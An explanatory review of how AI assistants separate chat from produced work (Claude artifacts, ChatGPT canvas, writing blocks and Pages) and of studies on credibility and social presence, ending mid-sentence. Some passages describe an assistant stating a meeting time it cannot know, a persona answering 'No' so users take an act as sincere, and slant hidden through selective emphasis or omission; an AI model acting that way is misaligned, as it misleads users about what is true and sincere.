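# Separating an AI assistant's conversation from the work it produces: effects on trust, anthropomorphism and persuasion

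## What is conversational framing, what is a deliverable, and why might it matter to keep them apart?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for things they will use outside the conversation, like an email to a client, a report or a piece of software. The reply then contains both the thing the user wanted and talk with the user about the task. Only some products mark the boundary between the two. A clearer boundary might help people judge AI output more accurately, treat the assistant less like a person and notice attempts to influence them, but few studies have directly tested replies divided in this way.

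On November 12, 2025, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published an AI assistant's conversational framing as part of a business story headlined "Auto sales rev up in October". The story ended with an offer of "an even snappier 'front-page style' version" and the question "Do you want me to do that next?" Mothership's *Pakistan news outlet admits to using AI to edit article* (2025) reproduced the paragraph and some of the scorn it drew on X. Dawn's *Regret* (2025), an editor's note published the day after the story, conceded that the paper had used AI to edit it and described the paragraph as "AI-generated artefact text". Dawn's policy forbids using AI to generate or edit news stories. The paper could remove the paragraph from its website but not from the printed copies, and a year later the case prompted Journalism Pakistan's *How do Pakistani newsrooms correct their mistakes?*, a review of how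 editors reach people who saw the original error.

The offer was an ordinary closing line from a chatbot, harmless in itself, and it caused trouble only because it appeared in the article.

### Splitting one reply

Conversational framing is what the assistant says to the user about the task, such as greetings, explanations, caveats and offers of further help. The deliverable is the text, code or other product that the user asked for and may use outside the chat. Leakage is framing that ends up in the deliverable, as happened at Dawn, or deliverable content that appears only in the framing.

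Suppose an analyst at a coffee company asks for a one-page summary of the European market for canned coffee, which she will forward to her director. An invented reply, figures included, might break down like this:

| Span of the reply | What it is | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help with this." | Greeting | Framing |
| "Below is a one-page summary. I put the growth figures first and kept the part on competitors short." | Description of the draft | Framing |
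| "Canned coffee in Europe, 2025. Retail sales rose 8 percent, mostly in Germany and Poland…" | The summary | Deliverable |
| "The 8 percent comes from a trade magazine. I could not find the survey behind it." | Caveat | Framing by position, though the director needs it too |
| "Would you like a version with charts?" | Offer of more | Framing |

The word "I" is a fair guide to which is which. In the description and the caveat it refers to the assistant; in the summary it could only refer to the analyst. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, has a neat instance. A user asks for a livelier version of a message introducing herself to a group, and the approved reply begins "Hi everyone, I'm Fiona!" Fiona is the user. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation starts instead with a remark about not needing the browsing tool, which answers a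 developer's instruction that the user never saw. (The example comes from the October 2025 text; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026.)

Users' messages are mixed in a similar way. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) has a category called "meta-conversation", in which people manage the exchange instead of pursuing the task. For example, they assign the assistant a persona, ask it to explain things as if to a five-year-old, or paste in an article for it to work on.

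The caveat in the market summary example is hard to classify. If the analyst reads it but forwards only the summary, her director sees an unqualified 8 percent. This is also leakage, in the opposite direction from Dawn's, and it is much harder to catch because nothing in the summary looks out of place. An assistant can avoid it by putting the caveat in a footnote to the summary, which makes it part of the deliverable. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports a related error from 2026. The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, and the text contained no leftover chatbot phrase that would have revealed the mistake.

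Another reason code comments are hard to classify is that they can contain caveats an assistant would otherwise put in the chat. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a translation of a Python function and wants only valid JavaScript in return. The approved reply opens with a comment explaining that the code is designed for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It seems reasonable to count this comment as part of the deliverable, since whoever maintains the code later will need the information, and to count a comment such as "changed this as you asked" as leakage.

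Sometimes the conversation and the deliverable are the same thing. When a person asks why she gets dizzy on standing up, the explanation is both the assistant's side of the conversation and all she asked for, so a box around it would not set it apart from anything. Essays fall between this case and those with a clear split. Language Log's *Claude's Declaration of Independence* reproduces an exchange in which a user chose a serious essay on AI autonomy from several options. Before writing the essay, Claude generated reasoning about whether to put it in the chat or in a file, since it felt like "a standalone artifact" but had grown out of the conversation.

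*Software as Content* (2026) goes further and rejects the division between conversation and deliverable for some kinds of work. It proposes that assistants build small interactive applications that both user and agent can act through, so that the artifact is "the conversation medium itself" rather than a display beside the chat. When a user changes a setting, they are both using the deliverable and sending a message. The two definitions work best for text and code that someone will use elsewhere.

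### Typography, channels and structure

Separation is any device that marks which part of a reply is framing and which is deliverable. The simplest kind is typographic, such as a different typeface or color, a ruled line, or a shaded box. It needs no second window, but it is only visual, and it tends to disappear when a user pastes the whole reply as plain text.

Channels put the two kinds of text in different places, such as a chat panel on one side of the screen and a document on the other, or two separate message streams. Claude's Artifacts and ChatGPT's canvas and writing blocks are similar commercial features. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes an earlier version, InkSync, a text editor where people could ask an AI model for changes in a chat pane or in comments. Almost half the requests in the chat pane were for changes to one passage and the rest were for changes to the whole document.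 People often asked for a change to one passage without indicating which. An interface that separates the conversation from the document therefore needs a way to show which passage a message is about.

Structure separates the deliverable from the conversation in the data. The model wraps the deliverable in tags, or the software stores it in its own field, so that a program can copy, file or check it without the surrounding text. Users may still see one undivided message on screen, in which case the structure could prevent leakage but could hardly change how anyone reads the reply.

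All of these devices depend on how the text has been divided into conversation and deliverable, and the model has usually made that division already. If the model puts its closing offer of help inside the document, a copy button makes the error worse, because it gives the user a reason to copy the document without reading to the end.

### Sincere and performative assertion

When a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, the reply OpenAI approves gives the case for and against. If the user instead asks for an argument that cities should cap buildings at three stories, the approved reply argues only for the cap, and readers need not conclude that the assistant favors it.

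The first reply is meant as a sincere assertion, a claim the speaker puts forward as true. The argument for the height limit is performative, meaning that it is produced on request and both sides know it is not the speaker's own claim. OpenAI uses neither term but states the principle in a note to another example, in which a user writing satire wants made-up government statistics and the assistant supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3 percent. The note reads, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". Philosophers also use "performative" for an utterance that itself performs an act, such as an umpire's call or an apology, and *Chatbot apologies* (2025) is about performatives in that sense.

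Whether a chatbot can assert anything is disputed. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) consider the objections that assertion seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions, some grasp of other minds, and a speaker for whom losing credibility would be bad. They reply that chatbots appear to switch between stating, pretending and quoting. People who complain that a model "hallucinates" already assume that it presents some of its output as fact, since they do not object to false sentences in a story it wrote on request. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a partial form of assertion that they compare to a toddler answering "zoo!" when asked about the day. They reject the idea that a chatbot merely speaks for someone else, as a child does when her father sends her to buy flour, because in ordinary chats it is not obvious whom the chatbot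 would be speaking for.

Interface designers need to know which sentences users have good reason to take as put forward as true. That question applies whichever account of chatbot speech is right, so designers don't need a full theory of assertion. Language models appear to handle a version of the same question. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compared the speaker implied by several models' judgments with four candidates. The most likely match was a speaker who may assert only what she believes, though this rule doesn't apply when she is reading aloud or teasing. The comparison covered only how models treat a speaker in test scenarios, so it doesn't show whether they signal the difference between assertion and other speech in their own replies.

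Both framing and deliverables can be sincere or performative. The analyst expects the 8 percent in her summary to be true, although it is in the deliverable. The conclusion of a persuasive essay is performative, but a user would normally expect the facts in it to be accurate. A conversational answer can also be a performance without the user knowing. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it answers with a flat "No." OpenAI permits this but acknowledges that the user may be unaware of the instruction. The developer knows the answer is an act, while the user has every reason to take it as sincere. Putting a box around deliverables would not help in this case because the exchange has no deliverable.

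### The user and the later reader

The analyst sees the whole reply, but her director sees only the one page. Unless the analyst mentions it, the director misses everything the framing conveyed, including the fact that an assistant wrote the page.

The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished between the animator, who delivers the words, the author, who composes them, and the principal, whose position they establish. A press secretary voices what speechwriters wrote on behalf of an office, and the podium with its official seal makes the arrangement plain. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) argues that generative AI brings the same split into everyday email and reports, where there is no podium and colleagues assume that the sender wrote the words. The study used a language model to code 1,250 interviews about AI at work from a public Anthropic dataset. Concerns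 over who can stand behind a piece of work came up in 45 percent of the interviews, and in 75 percent of those with scientists. Accounts of resisting this problem, for instance by checking citations or refusing to sign unfinished material, outnumbered accounts of letting it happen by 1.39 to 1. People were far more relaxed about hiding how much effort a piece of work had taken, and 82 percent of those cases involved creating or allowing the opacity. The interviews record what workers say they do. The study did not survey the people who later read the work or compare interfaces.

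The two audiences can have opposed interests. Dawn's readers found out about the AI editing only because the assistant's conversational text was printed with the article. If someone had copied only the article, the paper would have avoided the embarrassment, and its readers would have had no sign that it had broken its own policy.

### Three claims to test

The case for separation rests on three hoped-for effects, and each needs a prediction that could turn out false.

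Over-trust means believing an output more than its accuracy warrants. It supposedly happens because users accept fluent, obliging conversation in place of evidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that says a meeting is at 3 PM when it has no access to a calendar. Asserting something implies being in a position to know it, so the user relies on the claim, and the polite reply hides the model's lack of grounds for it. If this explanation is right, people should judge the same sentences more accurately when they read them outside the conversation.

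Discernment, the gap between how credible people find true content and false content, is a better measure of this than average belief. Suppose readers of a chat rate the credibility of true statements at 5.5 out of 7 and false ones at 4.5. If a divided layout lowers both ratings by a point, average belief falls but discernment is still 1.0, so readers have grown more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. A divided layout might also raise belief, since a page that looks like a finished report may carry more authority than a chat message.

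Over-reliance, which means acting on a wrong output, is a separate outcome. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as behavior, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone with a deadline may use a summary she half doubts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier work in which people answering medical questions fact-checked significantly less when they had access to AI, and did worse. That work compared having AI with not having it, and didn't test layout. A trial of separating conversation from deliverables would need to record what people check and use as well as what they believe.

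Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to a system. Greetings, apologies and the word "I" in the conversational framing suggest a person. The claim is that confining these cues to a marked area will make the deliverable read as the product of a tool, so users should score lower on questionnaires about social presence, their sense of dealing with an intelligent being. A fair test keeps the cues in both versions and changes only where they appear, because deleting them would test the effect of a colder assistant rather than the effect of separation. The opposite result is also quite possible here, because an assistant that chats in one panel and hands over finished work in another behaves much like a colleague.

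Hidden persuasion is influence on a person's views that they neither asked for nor notice. Separation is supposed to expose it by showing which words the assistant wrote to order and which it offers as advice. A user expects a slant in an essay she commissioned, so a push toward the same conclusion in the surrounding conversation should stand out. Researchers could test this by planting a slant in one place or the other, asking users whether they noticed it, and measuring how far their opinions moved. A slant is harder to expose this way when it is inside a deliverable that was supposed to be neutral. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omission among the forms of steering it forbids, and both could easily occur in a market summary. If the canned-coffee page left out the strongest competitor, the analyst could not tell from the layout, and her director would not even have the assistant's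 remark that it had kept that part short.

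## How do current assistants separate the two?

Claude opens substantial pieces of work in a window beside the conversation. ChatGPT did much the same until May 2026, but now usually puts drafts and code in editable blocks inside its replies. In word processors and code editors, the assistant works on the user's file and often shows its changes before they take effect. Anthropic and OpenAI promote these layouts as ways to edit, reuse and share work. In their launch posts and help pages, neither company claims that the layouts help people judge how much to trust the output or notice attempts to influence them.

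### Claude's Artifacts

An artifact is a piece of work that Claude shows in a separate window next to the chat. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* currently defines it as "anything Claude makes for you that you'd put in front of someone". Claude opens one when the content is significant, typically more than 15 lines, and makes sense without extra context from the chat. The user should also be likely to return to the content and to edit it or reuse it elsewhere.

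These criteria come close to the definition of a deliverable, but they add a minimum length, which excludes many ordinary requests. For example, a four-line email to a client is a deliverable, but Claude may well leave it in the chat, between a greeting and an offer of help.

The analyst's one-page summary of the canned-coffee market would probably qualify for a separate window. She would see the greeting and closing offer on one side of the screen and the summary on the other. The caveat about the 8 percent figure is harder to place. If Claude leaves it in the chat, the summary doesn't fully stand on its own, because a reader needs to know that nobody found the survey behind the number. Anthropic's criteria cover when to open a window but give little guidance on which sentences belong in it.

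Anthropic changed the feature on September 16, 2026. Artifacts made in a chat before then still work, and buttons at the top of the panel copy or download the content without the conversation. Paid subscribers can now also start from templates for documents, slides and designs, type in them directly, and export the result to formats such as Word and PDF. In a document, a user can highlight a passage and click "Edit with Claude" instead of describing the passage in the chat. Describing the passage was a problem for InkSync's users in 2023, who often asked for a change without saying where to make it.

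Some artifacts include their own conversation with an assistant. For example, a user can ask Claude to build a small app that calls Claude, and whoever opens the app can ask it questions or get coaching. The app is work that Claude produced for one user, but other people use it as an assistant.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can publish its work as a web page that updates while the session continues. In Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts*, an engineer investigating a software failure shares a page with a timeline, the suspected code changes and a chart of errors. Such a page can also include the agent's reasoning about the cause, which in an ordinary chat would be framing that the engineer's colleagues never see. Including it in the deliverable lets them understand what the agent found without her having to explain it. This solves the missing-caveat problem for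 later readers, but it also makes the assistant's account of its own work look like a finished report.

### OpenAI's path from canvas to blocks

OpenAI first addressed the same problem with canvas, a window for writing and coding that it launched on October 3, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), the company trained GPT-4o to open a canvas for requests such as a blog post about the history of coffee beans, but not for requests such as help with cooking dinner. Users could also ask for a canvas.

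The canvas window appeared to the right of the chat, typically when ChatGPT produced more than 10 lines. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT and how do I use it?* describes an editor in which people could type in the document, restore earlier versions and press "Show changes" to see additions and deletions. A shortcut called "Suggest edits" attached comments to particular passages, each with a button to apply the change. Other shortcuts, such as "Add final polish", changed the text before users could review the edits. The copy button copied the document without the chat.

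On May 28, 2026, OpenAI removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, and from GPT-5.5 Thinking. Paid users could still use canvas by switching to older models until OpenAI retired those. The *ChatGPT release notes* give no final date for canvas. By mid-November, OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, had an entry for writing blocks and code blocks but none for canvas.

The May announcement says that writing blocks and code blocks in the chat replaced canvas, but it doesn't give a reason. The closest thing to one came more than five months earlier, in a December 2025 post by the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*. Simo wrote that people had liked writing in canvas, but that it "pulled you out of the flow of conversation". Her post already promised writing blocks that people could edit in place or open in full screen. OpenAI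 therefore seems to have seen the distance between the conversation and the document as a drawback. That is a plausible motive for withdrawing canvas, but the company has not confirmed it.

A writing block is an editable area inside a ChatGPT reply. ChatGPT may create one for text that the user is likely to revise or reuse, including short texts like an email or a Slack message, and the user can also request one. According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, the user can type in the block, or select a sentence and ask for changes to it. Each block has its own button that copies only the draft. The user can also send an email draft from a connected account or open it in an email program without copying it.

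Code blocks work similarly. Since February 2026, users have been able to edit code inside the chat, and they can preview a web page or run some Python programs there.

In both kinds of block, the model usually decides where the deliverable begins and ends. In June 2026, OpenAI let users decide for themselves by highlighting any text in a reply and choosing "Start writing" to keep working on it. The analyst could use this to recover a caveat that ChatGPT had left outside the summary, if she noticed it. But if she used a keyboard shortcut to select the whole conversation, she would copy the framing along with the summary and lose the benefit of the block.

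### Complaints about the blocks, and the arrival of Pages

Several people who had relied on canvas objected on OpenAI's community forum. In *Writing Blocks Are Not a Replacement for Canvas*, the user cruz_diaz argued that a canvas let people develop one document over months, whereas writing blocks scattered documents across chats and people forgot which chat held which. While preparing the complaint, cruz_diaz lost track of part of the argument in the conversation and had to reconstruct it.

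*A 170-page real-world case study* is by a writer who had used canvas for several months to revise a manuscript of about that length. A writing block scrolled out of sight as the discussion continued. Opening the block in full screen kept the text in view but hid the discussion, which the writer needed to see at the same time.

In *Canvas again*, a screenwriter describes how they might discuss five solutions to a problem in the chat and put only the chosen one in the canvas, so anyone opening the document could tell what had made it into the story. They complained that writing blocks left discussion and content "once again mixed together", and that each full revision added another competing version to the chat. They conceded that ChatGPT had sometimes edited the canvas while they were still only discussing a change.

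Another user, in *Why remove Canvas instead of adding full screen mode to it?*, reported that canvas documents had disappeared from old chats, along with details they had typed in by hand. The thread's closing reply said that the capability people wanted was available and referred them to the help article on canvas. This seems to conflict with the release notes.

These posts are complaints from people who had built their work around one feature and were annoyed enough to write about losing it, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem was. The writers drew on their own experience to compare a side panel with blocks, and they cared about finding and revising documents. Nobody measured whether they judged the text more accurately in one layout than in the other.

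On September 29, 2026, four months after the change to canvas, OpenAI launched Pages, editable documents that live outside any one conversation, in a shared workspace for documents and files called Space. A user can turn a conversation into a Page, start from a template or write from scratch. Colleagues can edit the Page together, each with their own ChatGPT. They can also use comments to request an edit or hand over a task (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*), so the assistant takes instructions beside the text, in the same place as human colleagues.

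Pages restore the lasting document that the forum users wanted, but sharing a Page does not share the private chat behind it. If the analyst sends her summary to her director this way, the director will not see the caveat unless someone puts it in the Page, for example in a comment next to the 8 percent.

Pages was first available to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, then to Plus subscribers in November. It did not move all work out of the chat. In *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs*, Barlow (2026) liked the workspace until he had to go back to the chat to make a presentation.

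OpenAI, meanwhile, has moved toward combining the two for everyday questions. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to mix text with diagrams, calculators and games in one answer, a feature the company calls Intelligent UI. If someone asks how to split a restaurant bill and gets a working bill splitter with an explanation around it, separating the conversation from the work may not be useful.

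### Google, Microsoft and assistants inside the file

Google added a feature also named Canvas to its Gemini app in March 2025. The user selects Canvas when writing a request, edits the resulting document or code in a panel, and can export text to Google Docs. Gemini also works inside Docs, Sheets, Slides and Gmail, as Keverenge points out, which means many of Google's users never need to move their work out of a chat.

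Microsoft's Copilot Pages puts a page beside the chat. Users can turn a Copilot reply into what Microsoft calls a "durable artifact", or ask Copilot to create a page. In the first case, the user reads the reply and then decides what to keep separately from the chat.

When the assistant works inside a word processor, the document is already there and the conversation appears beside it. ChatGPT for Word, which OpenAI released in September 2026, drafts and revises text from a sidebar. Google's "Help me write" tool in Docs shows a draft first and lets the user decide whether to insert it. This separates text the user has accepted from text the assistant is only proposing, which is different from putting a box around finished work.

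Programmers have long used that division. A diff marks the lines a change would add and remove. OpenAI's coding agent Codex makes its changes in a separate copy of the project and presents them as diffs, which the user can edit, discard or turn into a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code). Code editors such as Cursor show the assistant's edits in the file itself, with controls to accept or reject them. A diff shows the exact change, and the assistant's description appears elsewhere on the screen, so a reviewer can check one against the other. But a long diff takes time to read, and a busy programmer can accept it based on the description alone.

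The table compares the main designs. Canvas appears as it worked before its withdrawal.

| Design | Where the deliverable sits | Who decides to separate it | Can the user edit it? | What the copy button takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude artifact | Window beside the chat | Claude, using published criteria, or the user by asking | Through Claude, and directly if it comes from a template | The content only in older artifacts; template artifacts have an export button |
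| ChatGPT canvas | Window to the right of the chat | ChatGPT, typically above 10 lines, or the user by asking | Yes | The document or code only |
| ChatGPT writing block | Inside the reply, with a full-screen option | ChatGPT, or the user by asking | Yes | The draft only |
| ChatGPT code block | Inside the reply | Usually ChatGPT | Yes, in supported blocks | The code only |
| ChatGPT Page | A shared document in Space | The user | Yes, together with colleagues | Colleagues open the Page, so sharing needs no copying |
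| Gemini Canvas | Panel in the Gemini app | The user, by selecting Canvas | Yes | The user can export text to Google Docs |
| ChatGPT for Word | The user's own Word file | The user, by working in Word | Yes | Changes made in the file need no copying |
| Codex diff | A marked-up list of changes to the code | The design of the tool | Yes, before accepting it | The user submits the changes as a pull request |

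Where a copy button exists, it leaves behind everything the model put outside the deliverable, stray offers and useful caveats alike.

### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI argued for canvas on the grounds that chat is awkward for work that needs editing and revision. On OpenAI Academy, its training site for users, it also cited speed and quality, and promised that people could draft documents "without the back-and-forth of copy/paste". Simo's reason for blocks was the flow of conversation. Anthropic recommends artifacts in Claude Code because they let a team look at the same page and spend less time on status updates. These are all claims about convenience, and none depends on the reader judging the text differently.

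One sentence in the canvas launch post bears more directly on trust. OpenAI wrote that canvas made it easier to "track and understand" ChatGPT's changes to code, and that it planned to improve "transparency" into such edits. A programmer who can see what changed is better able to catch a mistake, but OpenAI gave no figures on whether people caught more errors. The post does report tests of when the model opened a canvas and how well it edited and commented, though these did not measure users' judgment.

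OpenAI asks users to check the work its assistants produce. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) recommends the Chat mode for quick answers and short drafts, and the Work mode for larger tasks with "a clear, reviewable output". When OpenAI released its PowerPoint assistant, it told users to review important claims and numbers before sharing their slides. OpenAI doesn't promise in this advice that users will find a finished deck easier to doubt than a chat message.

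The companies say even less about anthropomorphism. OpenAI introduced canvas as a way to work with ChatGPT "side by side", compared the assistant to a copy editor and described GPT-4o as a "creative partner". In these descriptions, OpenAI was not advertising canvas as a way to make the assistant seem less like a person, whatever effect the layout has on users' impressions.

OpenAI has changed the framing itself, though, by updating a model in March 2026 to end fewer replies with teasers, including ones that begin "If you want…". The offer that Dawn printed was similar. If a model makes fewer such offers, fewer can leak into the deliverable, whether or not the interface puts it in a separate box.

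OpenAI has explicitly promised a visible boundary around content meant to influence people only for advertising. When it began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that they would always carry a "sponsored" label and be "visually separated from the organic answer". This separates what an advertiser paid for from what ChatGPT generated, but it doesn't help users with a slant in the answer itself. OpenAI has made no comparable promise about separating the assistant's conversation from the work it produces.

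## Do people judge the same text more accurately when it is not presented as conversation?

People seem to tell true information from false somewhat better when they read it as a document than when they get the same words in a conversation. The evidence comes from three experiments and is weaker for text chatbots than for voice assistants. All three replaced the conversation with a document, so none tested the current design of Claude and ChatGPT, which keeps both on the screen and marks the boundary between them.

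### The same health claims as an article, a chat and a forum post

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, gave 405 people four short health texts in Polish. Two were true: soaking the feet in warm water can help with a fever, and vitamin C does not prevent infections. The other two promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each person saw all four texts in one format, chosen at random, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. These were the averages:

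| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap (from unrounded averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Discernment, the gap in the last column, was almost twice as large for articles as for chats. Nearly all of the difference came from how people rated the false texts. Format had no detectable effect on ratings of the true ones.

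Average credibility alone would not reveal this. Across all four texts, it was 2.67 for articles and 2.82 for chats, a difference that is not statistically significant.

People believed true claims no more when they read them in an article than in the other formats, and they rated false claims lowest in articles, so the finished look of an article didn't make them more credulous. Readers of the chats doubted false claims less firmly, but their average rating for those claims was still below the midpoint of the scale.

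The forum result suggests that the problem is not limited to AI, because a forum is a conversation between people and readers found false claims most believable there. But the forum posts also came with a username that hinted at medical expertise, which could have made them more believable regardless of the conversational format.

Experience with language models didn't seem to help. Among people who saw the chats, frequent users of language models gave about the same ratings as people who rarely used them, for both true and false texts.

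The study has some limits. It used only two true and two false texts, and the evidence for the foot soak is modest. Four in five participants were women, and many were students taking part for course credit. After random assignment, the researchers also removed 49 people who could not say which format they had seen. The final groups were uneven, with 118 people in the forum group and 146 in the chat group, and may no longer have been quite comparable.

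### A chatbot that types and an assistant that talks

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in Britain with 1,222 people in total. Participants received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. The wording was the same for everyone, but some people read it on a static Wikipedia page, some watched a video of ChatGPT typing it, and some watched a video of Alexa speaking it.

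Half of the answers each person saw were accurate. The others contained two to four errors, including contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer correctly advised making loud noises if you meet a wolf, but explained that this would keep the wolf from noticing you.

In both experiments, people who listened to the voice assistant were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones than people who read the static page. The results for the typing chatbot, which is more relevant to ChatGPT and Claude, were less consistent. In the first experiment, chatbot users did not differ significantly from people who read the static page (p = 0.212). In the second, chatbot users did worse (p = 0.029).

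According to the paper's abstract, people did better with static text than with either conversational agent. For the typing chatbot, the evidence comes from the second experiment, which had more people in each group. The first experiment didn't detect a difference, but that doesn't contradict the second result, because a difference can exist without being detected.

The team also dropped two questions between the experiments. On one of them, about the number of bones in the body, people in both conversational groups had rated the accurate answer slightly less credible than the inaccurate one. Dropping that question should, if anything, have improved the results for the conversational formats, so it probably doesn't explain why the chatbot did worse in the second experiment. I think a small loss of discernment is likely, but one more experiment could easily change that conclusion.

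In the second experiment, half of the participants saw generic versions without the names ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia. The pattern was the same, so familiar brands did not explain it.

Participants also said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but they rated the actual answers as more credible when a conversational agent gave them. So asking users which layout they trust is a poor way to learn which one helps them judge a text.

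### Social presence as an explanation

Anderl and colleagues suspected that people apply the habits of human conversation to a chatbot, including the assumption that the other party is trying to be truthful. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, the typing chatbot averaged 3.72, the voice assistant 3.41 and the static page 2.49. In the second, the corresponding averages were 3.53, 3.26 and 2.56.

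The team then ran a mediation analysis to test whether conversational presentation affects credibility through its effect on social presence. In both experiments, the conversational agents produced more social presence, and people who felt more of it found the information more credible.

The effect of presentation did not shrink much once the analysis took social presence into account, though it should have if social presence were the main explanation. Anderl and colleagues suggest that other influences may have offset the effect of social presence. For example, participants found the conversational agents harder to follow overall, and people tend to believe what is easy to follow. But that difficulty came mostly from listening. The typing chatbot and the static page scored about the same on ease of understanding, so the offset may matter little to someone choosing between two kinds of text.

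The researchers measured social presence but didn't vary it, and they measured it after all the credibility ratings, so something else could have raised both social presence and credibility. Their analysis also explained only how credible people found the information overall, not the gap in credibility between accurate and inaccurate answers. Social presence may make people more likely to believe information in general without being the reason they are worse at spotting errors.

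The participants said they put about the same mental effort into the task in all three conditions. This is some evidence against another natural explanation, that people read a chat less carefully, though self-reports of effort are not very reliable.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found no effect of layout in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*. They showed 606 people still images of four texts, on subjects such as Canada and the US Senate, in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts, and competence ratings and reading times were nearly identical.

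The wording made more difference than the layout. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, and participants found ChatGPT's versions clearer and more engaging in every layout. If that clarity makes errors harder to notice, moving the text out of the chat will not remove that effect.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, did find an effect, in the opposite direction from the one they had predicted. In their second study, 1,059 people in Germany received information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a chatbot or a scientist. For some it unfolded gradually as a chat, with typing indicators. Others saw everything at once, under headings. The team expected the gradual version to seem less objective, because it would remind people less of a machine. People instead rated it as more objective and more credible, and its source as more trustworthy,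 whether that source was the chatbot or the scientist. (The first study, which tested a disclaimer, had no static version.)

Neither study measured how well people tell true claims from false ones, because the information in both was accurate. Greussing and colleagues wrote correct material about sunscreen, and Huschens and colleagues checked their AI-written texts and found no major mistakes. If a layout made people more likely to believe false claims, the effect could have gone undetected in either study.

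### What could explain the differences?

The table sets out the main differences in design.

| Study | Comparison | Did some texts contain errors? | Did the text unfold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Article, ChatGPT conversation, forum post | Yes | No | Lower discernment for the chat and the forum |
| Anderl and colleagues, first experiment | Static page, typing chatbot, voice assistant | Yes | Chatbot and voice only | Lower discernment for voice; no significant difference for the chatbot |
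| Same, second experiment | As above | Yes | Chatbot and voice only | Lower discernment for both |
| Huschens and colleagues | ChatGPT window, Wikipedia page, plain text | No | No | No difference in credibility |
| Greussing and colleagues, second study | Gradual chat, static page | No | Chat only | Higher credibility for the chat |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from whether the texts contained errors. The Polish-language study found no effect of format on true claims, and neither did Huschens and colleagues, who used only accurate texts. Anderl and colleagues instead suggest that the ChatGPT layout in the earlier study made its conversational nature less obvious. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images, and their chat format changed how people rated false claims.

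The sunscreen study is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because accurate information gained credibility there, probably because the text appeared gradually, as if being typed. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a large field study, supports this explanation. It analyzed votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of having the model write a new one. In the data, 265 texts had received votes under both conditions. These texts won 57 percent of their decisive votes when visitors watched them being written, and 29 percent when they appeared at once.

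Visitors also gave reasons that sounded like judgments of content. They were 7 percentage points more likely to call the identical text incorrect when it appeared all at once, and 12 points more likely to call it superficial. Some of the penalty came from contrast with the other answer, which was still unfolding beside it, but instant answers drew fewer thumbs-up even when both answers appeared instantly. Among answers that visitors watched unfold, slower ones did not win detectably more often.

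In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025), 297 participants watched an AI tool add text to a draft at different speeds, without any conversation. They rated the text highest when it appeared slightly faster than people normally read. They found the tool less human-like when text appeared almost instantly than at that speed or slower ones.

Typing can't be the only cause, since nothing moved on screen in the Polish-language study. But it complicates the results for the typing chatbot, which differed from the static page in both movement and layout. No one has yet shown people true and false texts in the same layout, with and without typing. If typing makes true and false texts more credible by the same amount, it doesn't reduce discernment. The compar:IA votes can't show whether typing affects discernment, because the researchers didn't sort the answers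 into right and wrong.

The health articles had a photograph and sharing buttons, which the chats lacked. I doubt that these explain the result, because a photograph that made a page look more professional should have helped the true articles too, but the study can't rule it out. Using the plain-text layout from Huschens and colleagues, with errors added to the texts, would give a cleaner comparison.

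Participants in all five experiments in the table observed someone else's exchange instead of taking part in one. Anderl and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the effect of real conversations, which should feel more social. That is plausible, but people who ask their own questions can also probe weak answers.

Studies in which people did use an assistant don't resolve this:

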